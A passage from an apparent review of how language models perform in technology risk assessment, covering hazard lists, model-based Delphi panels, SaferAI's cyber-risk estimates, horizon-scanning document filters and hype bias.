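The wording of the risks may also have raised the likelihood ratings. The prompt required the model to express each consequence "as a present certainty", and the rating cards showed the final consequence and its impact without the steps that led there. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three happening is 12.5%, but a rater who sees only the last step has no reason to multiply the probabilities.

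Newer models also use a narrow range when they rate hazards themselves. In August 2026, Marchi and Corbetta asked models from five companies, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the ten main risks of AI in a branch of lung medicine (*Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, 2026). No model rated the impact of any risk below 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. This is partly because asking for the top ten risks excludes minor ones, but the narrow range still gives little basis for ranking the risks.

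The models largely agreed on which risks exist. Their 50 entries fell into eight broad themes. Five themes appeared on all five lists, and the other three each appeared on four. But the models seemed to rank the risks differently from specialists. All five models listed deskilling, the loss of abilities that doctors no longer practise because AI does the work, but none ranked it above third. In an earlier survey of 118 specialists by the same researchers, it was the top research priority among twelve topics, with 89% support. That survey was about deskilling and asked what deserved research, so the comparison only weakly suggests that models underrate the risk.

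Agreement among models can also mislead if they share tendencies. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 221 of 241 models usually named loss of control over AI as the primary cause.

### Prompts and training change the list

Two studies from 2024, both using models now long out of date, show how much a hazard list depends on the method used to obtain it. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) took 514 descriptions of AI systems from news articles and had four models write one negative impact for each. Two of the models, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, had been trained by their developers to follow requests (instruction tuning). The researchers trained the other two, GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, on about 32,000 examples of negative impacts reported in the news.

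The researchers sorted the results into ten categories. GPT-4 produced nothing on AI-generated content, such as fake images that hamper police work, or on the safety of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Mistral-7B-Instruct produced nothing on AI-generated content or AI governance. The two news-trained models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3, covered all ten categories, but 9% of Mistral-7B's outputs and 15% of GPT-3's were not negative impacts.

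GPT-4's omissions are less serious than they sound. The two categories it missed made up only 3.1% of the news sample's impacts (about 16 of 514). Each model gave just one impact per system, so a hazard it always ranked second would never appear. A current model asked for 50 hazards would probably cover all ten categories. About a quarter of GPT-4's answers concerned economic harm, compared with a tenth of the impacts in the news sample.

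The comparison also favoured the news-trained models because its categories came from the news. Newspapers are a poor record of which hazards are most serious, and a model trained on them may learn which hazards attract attention. Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that news coverage has its own biases. Their result is stronger evidence that training changes which hazards a model selects than that training on news improves the selection.

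A more detailed prompt can broaden a list without any training. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for uses of facial recognition, rather than hazards, in 46 areas of life, from education to farming. Many hazards come from uses that a developer did not expect. The model listed 138 uses, which covered 72 of the 75 that the researchers found in 97 papers, although the researchers counted loose matches. One of the three it missed was smart glasses that display strangers' names and social media activity, an obvious threat to privacy.

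Sixteen of the 138 uses did not appear in any of the 3 million paper abstracts the researchers searched. They included checking the identities of asylum seekers and identifying illegal loggers. The long list of areas also led to some nonsensical uses, such as using facial recognition to detect plant diseases, although the model labelled this use as unlikely.

GPT-4 also classified each use under the EU's AI Act as prohibited, high-risk, or limited or low risk. Its labels matched the majority view of compliance experts in 94.5% of cases. But the experts agreed only moderately with one another, and they saw each label and its justification before giving their own view. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that some may have just accepted the label. In a fair test, the experts would classify the uses before seeing GPT-4's labels.

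### Cars, chemicals and industrial plants

No study like Fröhling and colleagues' appears to exist for biotechnology or new materials. The closest evidence outside AI products comes from engineering, where hazard analysis is a routine part of design.

Models can find links between hazards and losses that experts left out. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a test on 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook of a widely used safety analysis method. The model linked some hazards to losses that the handbook's experts had not connected, and the researchers agreed with those links on reflection. But for a radiation therapy system, it found every link in the handbook and apparently many false ones. Results can also change from run to run. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes how researchers applied a model-based hazard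 analysis tool to itself. One of the hazards it listed was that engineers might treat a single run as a stable result.

Chemical applications are at an early stage. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents studied the hazards of an ammonia plant and listed 72 accident scenarios and 46 recommended actions. Of their 104 initial risk ratings, 59 were high or very high. No human hazard team has reviewed the study, so its length is not evidence of quality. Ammonia plants are also an easy case because they are an old technology with well-documented accidents.

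In toxicology, *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* reports that models, mainly ChatGPT, helped find and summarise studies on the safe daily exposure to one chemical, but their outputs varied. The review *Advancing the Discovery of Emerging Contaminants* describes using models to spot new hazards in accident reports as an emerging field. It adds that the need to check results by hand remains an obstacle to regulators' acceptance.

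For the largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects. In each case, certified engineers had analysed the same malfunction, a car that applies driving force when it should not. The paper tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. Each model received a traffic situation, including details such as the road layout, weather and speeds, and described what could happen and who might be hurt. The model then rated how often people are exposed to the situation, how severe the injuries would be and how easily those involved could avoid them. A standard table converts these three ratings into a safety class.

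Another model scored the descriptions against the engineers' on a scale from 0 to 1. With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 for identifying the people at risk. The best score for explaining how the situation would lead to the hazardous event was 0.20, and the models often left out details of the situation that were critical to the danger. Fröhling and colleagues' specialists found something similar, although in this study the prompt included those details.

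The models were also poor at assigning the safety class. The best score was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives every class equal weight. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made one dangerous error much more common, raising the share of cases needing special safety measures that they put in the class requiring none from 14.9% to 41.0%. Two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time, so the task is not hopelessly subjective, though the engineers were checking existing answers rather than starting afresh. An office that takes a hazard from a model's list would therefore need better evidence than the model's own rating to decide how serious the hazard is.

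## Panels of models that estimate the size of a risk

An office with a list of hazards still has to estimate how likely and how severe each one is. Nobody can measure this for a new technology, so risk analysts usually ask a panel of experts and combine their answers with some version of the Delphi method. A three-round study typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replace the experts with copies of a language model, which finish in minutes. The copies give much the same answers as people on some questions, but two leading models differ sixfold on others, and telling the copies to act as different people does little to vary their estimates.

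### How Scalable Delphi works

The five panellists are copies of the same model with different personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. All five receive the same question and evidence, and each independently gives an estimate with reasons. The process then follows the usual Delphi pattern, with a model as mediator, summarising the estimates and arguments between rounds. The panel's answer is the mean of the final estimates.

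In symbols, panellist j's estimate in any round is

pⱼ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F)

where M is the model, Q the quantity to estimate, E the evidence, πⱼ the persona and F the mediator's summary of the previous round, which is empty in the first. With k panellists, the result is

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

where the estimates are those of the last round. Only the persona differs between panellists, so any disagreement between them must come from it or from the randomness in the model's output.

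The procedure is cheap. In a later version of the paper, a panel of GPT-5.1 copies answered five questions in five minutes for $1.69.

A model panel's output needs to be numerical so that it can be scored. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes an earlier panel that gave no probabilities. In each of 12 runs, 5 or 15 copies of GPT-4o-mini, with randomly assigned nationalities and careers, discussed the future of generative AI over five rounds. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs, and environmental sustainability in three. The recurring themes may reflect the opening questions or the model's tendencies as much as likely developments. The model's knowledge of this fast-moving field was also more than a year out of date.

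### Testing without a known answer

Lorenz and Fritz can't check estimates of quantities that nobody can observe, so they test the panel for two properties that any good estimator should have. It should be calibrated on similar quantities that people can measure. Its estimates should also improve when it receives relevant information and fall back towards uninformed guesses when it loses that information. Failing either test would disqualify a panel, but Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that a panel could pass both and still be unreliable.

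For the measurable quantities, the researchers used the scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the hidden one. The table gives the correlation between the panel's estimates and the true scores, for panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded.

| Benchmark | Agents and tasks | Names and descriptions removed | Full information |
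|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10 agents finding, exploiting and fixing real software flaws | About 0.82 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Cybench | 16 agents solving 40 hacking puzzles | Near zero or negative | 0.87–0.95 |
| CyberGym | 12 agents reproducing 1,507 software flaws | About 0.5–0.7 | Above 0.94 |

The later version of the paper reports full-information correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. Memory explains little of this success. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared after both models' knowledge cutoffs. Cybench appeared before them, but when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall its scores without any evidence, GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 19 percentage points and Opus 4.1 by 13. The panels' average error was less than 5 points.

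### A missing score is easier than a new technology

In these tests the panel could see how similar agents had scored. One panellist sensibly estimated GPT-4o's score at around 30% because it judged the model weaker than one that scored 38% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%. On BountyBench, even a forecaster who gave the average score for each type of task would have achieved a correlation of 0.79. With a new technology, the panel would have no similar cases with known probabilities of harm. Asbestos would have been much easier to judge in 1906 with a table of death rates for 15 similar dusts.

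A high correlation also doesn't show that estimates are calibrated, since a panel whose estimates were all exactly twice the true rate would have a perfect correlation. The later version measures calibration directly. On CyberGym, the panels' estimates were off by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points on average after grouping similar estimates, more than chance would explain. On the other two benchmarks, chance could account for the errors. An error of 3 points hardly matters when the true rate is 40%, but it is larger than the whole difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of disaster. The panellists' plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases.

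The evidence test has a similar limit, because it shows that a panel's estimate moves in the right direction but not that it moves by the right amount. Lorenz and Fritz asked GPT-5.1 how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2300 in a hot climate. When they added a few years of recent measurements, which lay almost exactly on the older trend, the median estimate fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The lack of acceleration is a reason to expect somewhat less melting, but Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that a cut of a fifth is correct.

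### How close the models came to human panels

In an earlier study, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that an attacker with an AI model's help would succeed in developing malware. The experts were told to assume a 25% chance of success without AI. For each of five Cybench puzzles, they estimated the chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest the AI could solve. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to their panels of AI models.

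GPT-5.1 differed from human Panel A by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Lorenz and Fritz emphasise this comparison, but it uses the panel that GPT-5.1 happened to be closer to. GPT-5.1 was therefore at least 11.6 points from Panel B on average. Opus 4.1 differed from Panel A by 12.8 points. Its estimates were generally higher than Panel A's, while Panel B's were lower, so it was even further from Panel B. Two human panels that disagree this much can't both be accurate, so closeness to one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

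The models differed most from both human panels on a puzzle called "Unbreakable", estimating a 51 to 61% chance of success, compared with 30 to 39% for the humans. The human experts had noticed that the puzzle was technically easier than the fastest team's solving time suggested. Lorenz and Fritz think this may explain the models' higher estimates. If so, models from two companies missed the same flaw in the evidence.

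### SaferAI's ransomware estimates

The research group SaferAI has used simulated experts in actual risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The product is the expected yearly loss, which plays the same role as p × L in the priority formula. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the modelling requires expert judgement because no direct measurement links an AI system's test scores to these quantities.

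A single scenario can require about 50 estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to assess one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessed this scenario and the study's eight other scenarios.

In the ransomware scenario, the personas' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of the other quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each half as large, their product is an eighth as large. The experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the personas'. Murray and colleagues think the personas' totals may be too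 low, though there is no outcome to check either group's estimates against.

The personas were also inconsistent. They sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that it could solve the easier ones too. The human experts also made mistakes, and one gave an estimate that was only a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked it. But the experts became more uncertain as they considered more capable AI, and they gave more weight to extreme losses, which can dominate the expected loss. The personas' uncertainty showed no such pattern.

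Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think they can help set priorities. Even that use is doubtful, because errors that affect some scenarios more than others can change how the scenarios rank. In two of the nine scenarios, the personas' estimates implied that current AI reduced the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the personas' view that AI tools would hinder attackers and partly to a technical fault, in which the personas replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones and so lowered the average.

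Lorenz and Fritz later asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 the same ransomware questions. The table shows the panels' median answers for the most capable AI considered. The last row is the product of the two rows above it, as a rough guide.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
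| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1 was fairly close to the experts, but Opus 4.1's figures imply 13 times as many attempts as the experts' figures do. An office could not correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, had tended to give lower figures than the experts. The written reasons would not have helped the office choose between the models either. Both panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and market saturation but drew very different conclusions about how many attackers those limits would allow.

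Multiplying many narrow estimates may be a mistake. In the comments on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one reader argued that experts would do better if asked directly about the total damage. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and growing losses lead defenders to spend more, but a model that treats its factors as independent leaves out both reactions. SaferAI's researchers replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and make experts more likely to have the same scenario in mind. They conceded that combining the answers might cancel the benefit, and they hope to compare the two approaches. An office that estimates p, L and a separately has the same problem.

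Researchers have not settled how far to trust these panels. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes simulated experts as promising, but how well calibrated these simulated experts are against known outcomes remains an open question.

### When two models make the same mistake

GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 made similar predictions on the benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz take this as a sign that the estimates reflect the task and not the quirks of one model, and the true benchmark scores support that reading. But when the true answer is unknown, similar estimates could equally come from a shared error, and the later version of Lorenz and Fritz's paper contains a clear example.

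One ransomware question was meant to ask for the average ransom among victims who pay, and the human experts understood it that way. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. But four of the five panellists in each model panel started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. For the least capable AI considered, each panel's first-round estimates averaged about $254,000. Models from two companies therefore agreed almost exactly on an answer that was less than half of the $550,000 in the briefing.

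Discussion made one panel's estimates less accurate. The only Opus 4.1 panellist to interpret the question correctly had estimated $575,000. After seeing the mediator's summary, it wrote "I was an outlier on the high side" and cut its estimate to $275,000. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its interpretation and correctly suggested that the others had factored in the chance of payment. *An LLM-based Delphi Study* had expected such bandwagon effects to be negligible among models, because no panellist has a stronger personality than the others.

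The calculation behind the Opus 4.1 panel's error appeared in the model's private reasoning but not in the explanations it gave with its estimates, so checking those explanations would not have exposed the error. Once Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every first-round estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. An office could catch some errors of this kind by first giving a few of its questions to people.

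### Whether personas add diversity

Averaging improves a panel's estimate when its members make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel. If they all make the same mistake, the average preserves it, and their agreement makes the answer look more certain than it is. Several studies have tested whether giving copies of a model different personas makes them differ in a useful way, and the results are mostly discouraging.

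Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security specialists with five identical superforecaster personas. On the malware questions, this changed GPT-5.1's estimates by only 3.0 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1's by 1.9. They conclude that good calibration comes mainly from the Delphi procedure rather than the personas' expertise. But they didn't test the panels without the procedure, and the questions had no known answers, so the experiment can't show what the procedure contributes. In the later version, changing the underlying model moved estimates by 4.8 points, and changing the persona moved them by 2.4. After the mediator's summary, changing the model still moved estimates by 4.4 points, but changing the persona moved them by only 0.5, so the discussion removed most of the variation between personas.

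A much larger test gave a similar result. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) used more than 2,000 personas to repeat 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The persona descriptions proved unnecessary, and the models' forecasts varied far less than those of the human panel. Murray and colleagues likewise suspect that their five personas were too similar. In their trials, a second round did not improve the estimates, although it usually does with human panels.

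More detailed personas can produce plenty of disagreement. A pilot for *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a study of models in democratic debate, based personas on groups of real survey answers. This raised a measure of initial diversity of views from about 7.5 to 27.7, above the human level of about 18.8. But the discussions still did not resemble human ones. People's preferences tended to converge while their views on the underlying considerations stayed stable, and the personas did the reverse. Disagreement among personas also does not by itself make their errors independent, since a persona written as a pessimist will give a higher risk estimate without having any more information about the risk.

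Real differences in models or information seem to help more. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies, though the underlying study did not directly measure whether the different models made different errors. The review also reports that panellists given different evidence avoided herding and made more substantive revisions than those given the same evidence. Human experts already differ in this way, because a toxicologist and a factory inspector have read different documents and seen different accidents. An office could imitate this by giving one panellist the accident reports, another the exposure data and a third the patents.

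## Models that filter documents for horizon-scanning offices

Before an office can estimate the risk of a technology, someone has to find it among thousands of papers, patents, funding calls and news stories. A person needs about 89 seconds to screen one paper, according to *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026). At that rate, 10,000 papers would take nearly 250 hours.

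Models can reduce this reading, and some offices already use them for it, but they can also cause staff to miss a crucial document. This risk is much greater when a model removes documents than when it only changes the order in which people read them.

### From search results to a reading list

The NIHR Innovation Observatory, a horizon-scanning centre for health care at Newcastle University, has built two tools for this work. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools and reports tests of them.

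The first tool, SCANAR, searches the news and uses no AI of its own. An analyst uploads a list of queries, and the program sends each one to Google News, collects up to 100 articles per query and merges duplicates. It ranks the articles by how high Google placed them, then by how many queries found them. Analysts used to save only the articles they thought relevant. SCANAR saves everything it retrieves, so they can go back through the results if they later find they missed a technology.

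The second tool, AIDOC, sorts documents by relevance:

1. The analyst marks at least three relevant documents.
2. A small neural network trained on scientific text turns every document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. AIDOC compares each unread document with up to ten of the relevant ones, picked at random, and moves the most similar to the top.
4. The analyst reads from the top, marks more documents and sorts again.

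The measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The similarity score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the documents have little in common. An experimental version adds a conventional classifier and a language model, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini. The language model receives the scan's inclusion criteria, outputs yes or no for each document and quotes the passage it relied on. A yes adds 1 to the document's similarity score, which ranks it above documents that got a no.

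AIDOC removes nothing, so a relevant document is lost only if the analyst stops reading before reaching it.

### How much reading the tool saves

Schmidt and colleagues replayed 12 finished horizon scans and four literature reviews in which people had already read every document. They measured how much reading an analyst could have skipped while still finding 95% of the relevant documents. Their headline figure is a saving of about 65%, but the average over all 16 sets was 50%, not counting the 5% that reading in random order would save. The literature reviews were much easier than the scans, and the published figures for the 12 scans alone average about 39%.

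The results varied greatly between scans:

| Scan | Documents | Relevant | Found after reading half, by similarity alone | Found after reading half, full version | Reading needed to find the last one, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's health funding calls | 677 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Trials of AI technologies | 1,727 | 143 | 97% | 99% | 64% |
| News on health screening | 261 | 57 | 88% | 96% | 66% |
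| News on quantum technology | 1,262 | 254 | 53% | 88% | 95% |
| Trials of repurposed medicines | 280 | 74 | 55% | 53% | 97% |

The tool failed on repurposed medicines because the trial entries lacked the necessary information, a problem no sorting method could have fixed. Analysts had to look up each medicine elsewhere.

The quantum scan is the closest of the five to a search for unknown hazards, since many of its articles described distant and unspecific uses. Ranking by similarity alone did hardly better than chance. Using the language model helped a great deal, but the last relevant article still turned up near the end. When Schmidt and colleagues stopped counting the vague and distant articles as relevant, the tool found 96% of the remaining 168 after half the reading. The vague articles had therefore caused most of the tool's errors. Analysts had also struggled with them and kept too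 many, so some of those errors may have been sensible rejections.

All these savings depend on hindsight, because an analyst partway through a scan doesn't know how many relevant documents remain. Schmidt and colleagues also tested a statistical rule that estimates when the analyst has probably found 95% of the relevant documents. With its standard setting, the rule met that target and saved 20% of the reading on average. A looser setting saved 32%, but in some runs the analyst would have found only 93 or 94%. An office that wants a safe stopping point should probably expect to save about a fifth of its reading.

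Even then, "relevant" means whatever a single analyst kept. If the analyst wrongly rejected a document, the test counts ignoring it as a success.

### Filters for regulation and disease

For their University of Strathclyde study, *Large Language Model Application for Regulatory Horizon Scanning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2025) collected 10,471 items of commentary on a proposed UK rule against greenwashing (misleading environmental claims) by financial firms. An automated filter removed duplicates, unintelligible text, brief opinions and anything that did not explicitly discuss the rule or its consultation. GPT-4o then summarised the concerns of firms and investors and forecast the final guidance.

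The description of the filter does not include the number of useful items it discarded. The filter would have discarded a comment that described a problem with green investment products but did not mention the rule, even if the problem was serious. The forecast is also weak evidence of foresight, because the regulator had already published draft guidance and the final version was likely to resemble it. Two of the ten concerns in GPT-4o's summary are based on the same quotation, a weakness it shares with the hazard lists described earlier.

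In infectious disease, the plans are more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) reviews possible uses of AI for VigIA, a Brazilian project on whether AI-assisted scanning is feasible. Models would suggest sources, monitor them and raise alerts, and people would review the results. Miles and colleagues regard such outputs as "provocations, or starting points" for discussion. In April 2024 they asked Microsoft's Copilot for types of early signs of an outbreak, and it gave a list including unusual animal deaths and a rise in fever cases. When they asked which signs might predict spread beyond the initial outbreak, it gave practically the same answer, although spread also depends on other things, such as travel and crowding. Current models would probably do better.

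### Who decides at the European Food Safety Authority

At the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), networks of national experts and stakeholders judge which issues are emerging risks. In 2025, the authority considered 55 topics, analysed 43 in depth and referred 25 to the networks (Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues, 2026, *2025 EFSA Annual Report Emerging Risks and Horizon Scanning Activities*). The networks concluded that four were emerging risks and four were not, and asked for more information on the other 17.

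EFSA's definition of an emerging risk includes new hazards, but all four confirmed risks were known hazards with increased or unexpected human exposure. One was a deadly toxin in home-fermented corn. Four cases are too few to show a bias, but they fit a broader complaint from HOLiFOOD, a European project that applies AI to food data. The project's description in *Improving food safety risk analysis for safer European food systems* (Open Access Government, 2026) states that current monitoring systems "typically focus on known hazards".

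EFSA's sources may contribute to this. The material it scanned in 2025 and 2026 includes foresight reports by the insurer AXA and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (EFSA, 2026). Someone has already noticed and named any hazard that appears in such a report.

At least one national food authority uses AI to support its horizon scanning. According to EFSA's minutes of a June meeting, *Thematic Join Session (TjS)* (2026), the Dutch authority scans with the help of staff networks, workshops and "emerging AI tools". The results feed a "trend radar" that informs its strategic planning. The AI tools seem to suggest topics rather than remove them, but helping to choose topics for the radar also influences which ones are left out.

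### What literature screening reveals about lost documents

Scanning offices rarely measure what their filters miss. Systematic reviews, which try to collect every study on a question, provide much better data on misses. Reviewers check each title and abstract against written inclusion and exclusion criteria, and researchers can compare a model's decisions with the reviewers' decisions.

Huotala and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,726 papers from 24 reviews in software engineering. Eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected an average of 59% of the relevant papers. Seven older models rejected 49%, mainly because they were less strict. Of the papers that Opus 4.7 kept, 75% were relevant, compared with 51% for the much older GPT-4o, but Opus 4.7 rejected 62% of the relevant papers and GPT-4o rejected 36%. An office that fears missing a hazard would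 do better with GPT-4o, although Opus 4.7 made fewer errors overall.

Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, and some criteria required facts that abstracts seldom contain, such as the year of publication. Stronger models with better prompts would probably miss fewer relevant papers. But the choice of review mattered more than the choice of model. When Huotala and colleagues pooled the results of nine models on the full set of 34,528 papers, the models had missed 18% of the relevant papers in one review and 85% in another. A scanning office therefore can't assume that a published accuracy figure will hold for its own documents.

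Medical results from 2026, which Huotala and colleagues summarise, are just as uneven. In one test on health-technology assessment, researchers first tuned the procedure on 1,000 abstracts, and the models then kept every relevant paper and correctly rejected 86 to 93% of the others. In another, the share of relevant papers that GPT-5.1 kept ranged from 32% to 72%. A safety office could seldom tune a filter as in the first test because, as noted earlier, confirmed examples are scarce.

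### Why models drop relevant papers

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues examined individual disagreements between people and models in six software engineering reviews (*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, 2026). They mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, both now old. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.52 to 0.77, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

How an office combines models can change this figure drastically. In the review with the highest agreement, a paper was included only if all three models accepted it. If acceptance by either Gemini or GPT-4.1 mini had been enough, the models would have included 228 papers, compared with the human reviewer's 33, and kappa would have been 0.13. Gemini had treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as a sign that the study took place in the software industry.

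Models often wrongly rejected papers because they read a term too narrowly or expected the abstract to contain it. One model did not count Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry, though the company develops software. In a review of women's participation in open-source projects, models rejected papers about people leaving projects because the abstracts didn't use words such as "participation". In a review of expert judgement, a model rejected a paper on estimating software effort that did not mention the topic in its abstract, while people kept it in case the full text did. Early research on a hazard may pose the same difficulty, since a paper announcing a useful new material is unlikely to mention how dust from the material affects the lungs.

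### How agreement depends on the criterion

Nine models in Huotala and colleagues' study agreed closely with each other overall, with an average of 0.86 on Gwet's AC1, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This says little about sensitivity. About 88% of the papers were irrelevant, so the models could agree on most decisions while each lost a large share of the relevant papers. Their agreement on individual criteria varied far more:

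| Criterion | Agreement between models |
|---|---|
| The paper is not in English | 0.91–1.00 |
| The topic is the quality of code comments | 0.97 |
| The study explicitly addresses the privacy of apps | 0.62 |
| The paper seeks only to improve a measure such as accuracy | 0.44 |
| The paper mentions the topic only in an introductory statement | 0.26 |

Clearer wording helped only a little. Huotala and colleagues split one long criterion covering language, peer review and research method. The newer models then agreed perfectly on whether papers were in English, but their agreement on research method was 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 for the original criterion. In the seven reviews with revised criteria, the share of relevant papers lost fell from 88% to 83%.

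Adding criteria also makes a filter more likely to exclude relevant papers, because a single wrong judgement can be enough to reject one. If a model judges each of six criteria correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a relevant paper passes all six only 74% of the time. An office that required a technology to be new, plausible, severe and neglected would miss hazards for the same reason.

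The criterion "This research could help someone cause serious harm" is much more like those at the bottom of the table than those at the top. Published error rates for models that screen research for misuse potential are hard to find, and an office should not assume these models would match the best results from medicine.

### Hazards that match no description

Most of these filters compare a document with either a written criterion or a set of examples that the office already has. This works well for finding a known hazard in a new place. If an office in 1898 had given AIDOC examples of reports on lead poisoning, it might well have found Lucy Deane's report on asbestos, because both concern workers harmed by what they handle. A report of an entirely new kind of harm would have ranked low because it resembled none of the examples. An office can instead ask a language model to keep anything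 potentially dangerous, which requires no examples, but that criterion is very vague.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, finds early signs of new technologies by applying text mining and clustering to scientific papers and patents, without starting from a description of what to look for. According to Interoperable Europe's *JRC Report highlights Europe's position in scientific research* (2025), the method dates from 2019, before today's language models. Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini (2025) report that it identified 221 such signs in 2024, up from the 93 that the Joint Research Centre listed for 2021.

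This method only suggests technologies, but it can miss some. A cluster needs several similar documents, so a single report such as Deane's could not form one. The list would also need further triage, because 221 technologies are too many for an office that can review 20, and because the list is meant to support innovation and competitiveness as well as regulation.

Analysts read only the documents a filter keeps, so an office learns much more about the irrelevant documents the filter keeps than about the relevant ones it discards. Suppose a filter passes 1,000 of 10,000 documents and analysts find 100 of those 1,000 useful. If the 9,000 discarded documents contain 5 more useful ones, the filter's sensitivity (the share of useful documents it keeps) is 95%. If they contain 100 more, it is 50%, but the office sees the same result in both cases.

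An office may eventually learn from some harm that its filter missed a subject, but it can trace the mistake only if it has kept the discarded documents. SCANAR's saved results make this possible for news, and they would also let an office read a sample of what it rejected. *Horizon Scanning Updates* (Bottex, 2025) describes a similar safeguard at EFSA, which labels a signal "concluded" when it goes no further. Without such records, a filter can keep making the same mistake. The risk is greater for a filter like AIDOC, which learns from the documents analysts have already kept and so gets no examples of subjects that never reach them.

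## Do models favour the technologies that are most promoted?

A model can underrate a little-known hazard even if it reads every document about it, because its judgement comes from training text that covers some technologies far more than others. Hype mirroring means rating a technology's importance or danger by how much people discuss and promote it. In experiments from 2026, models overestimated salaries for AI jobs and the number of AI degrees, and they rated events as more severe when the headlines were emotional. No published study appears to test whether hype changes how models rank hazards, so results like these are only indirect evidence about its effect on triage.

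### How attention could distort a ranking

Technologies that attract attention make up more of a model's training text, and much of that text is favourable. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) notes that the media have tended to stress the benefits of new technologies more than the risks. Scientists also promote their work more than they used to. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites an analysis of about 2.4 million abstracts from US-funded biomedical research, in which promotional adjectives became significantly more common between 1985 and 2020. Hype also drives investment, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which presumably brings more coverage.

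Search can add to the imbalance, since a popular subject has more pages to find and tools such as SCANAR rely on Google's ranking of the news. *CogBias* (2026) describes how people judge how common a danger is by how easily they recall examples, and so overestimate memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides. Public attention may affect models in a similar way, since the examples they produce most readily are probably those that their training text repeats most often.

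A model may therefore overrate a technology's danger because people discuss that danger a lot. It may also overrate the technology's promise. A model that expects wide use will expect any harm to reach more people, which raises the loss L in the priority formula. But promise can also make a technology seem safer. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that research on subjects from gene technology to nuclear energy has consistently found that people think useful technologies are safer. A model with the same tendency would underrate the hazards of the technologies that companies promote most.

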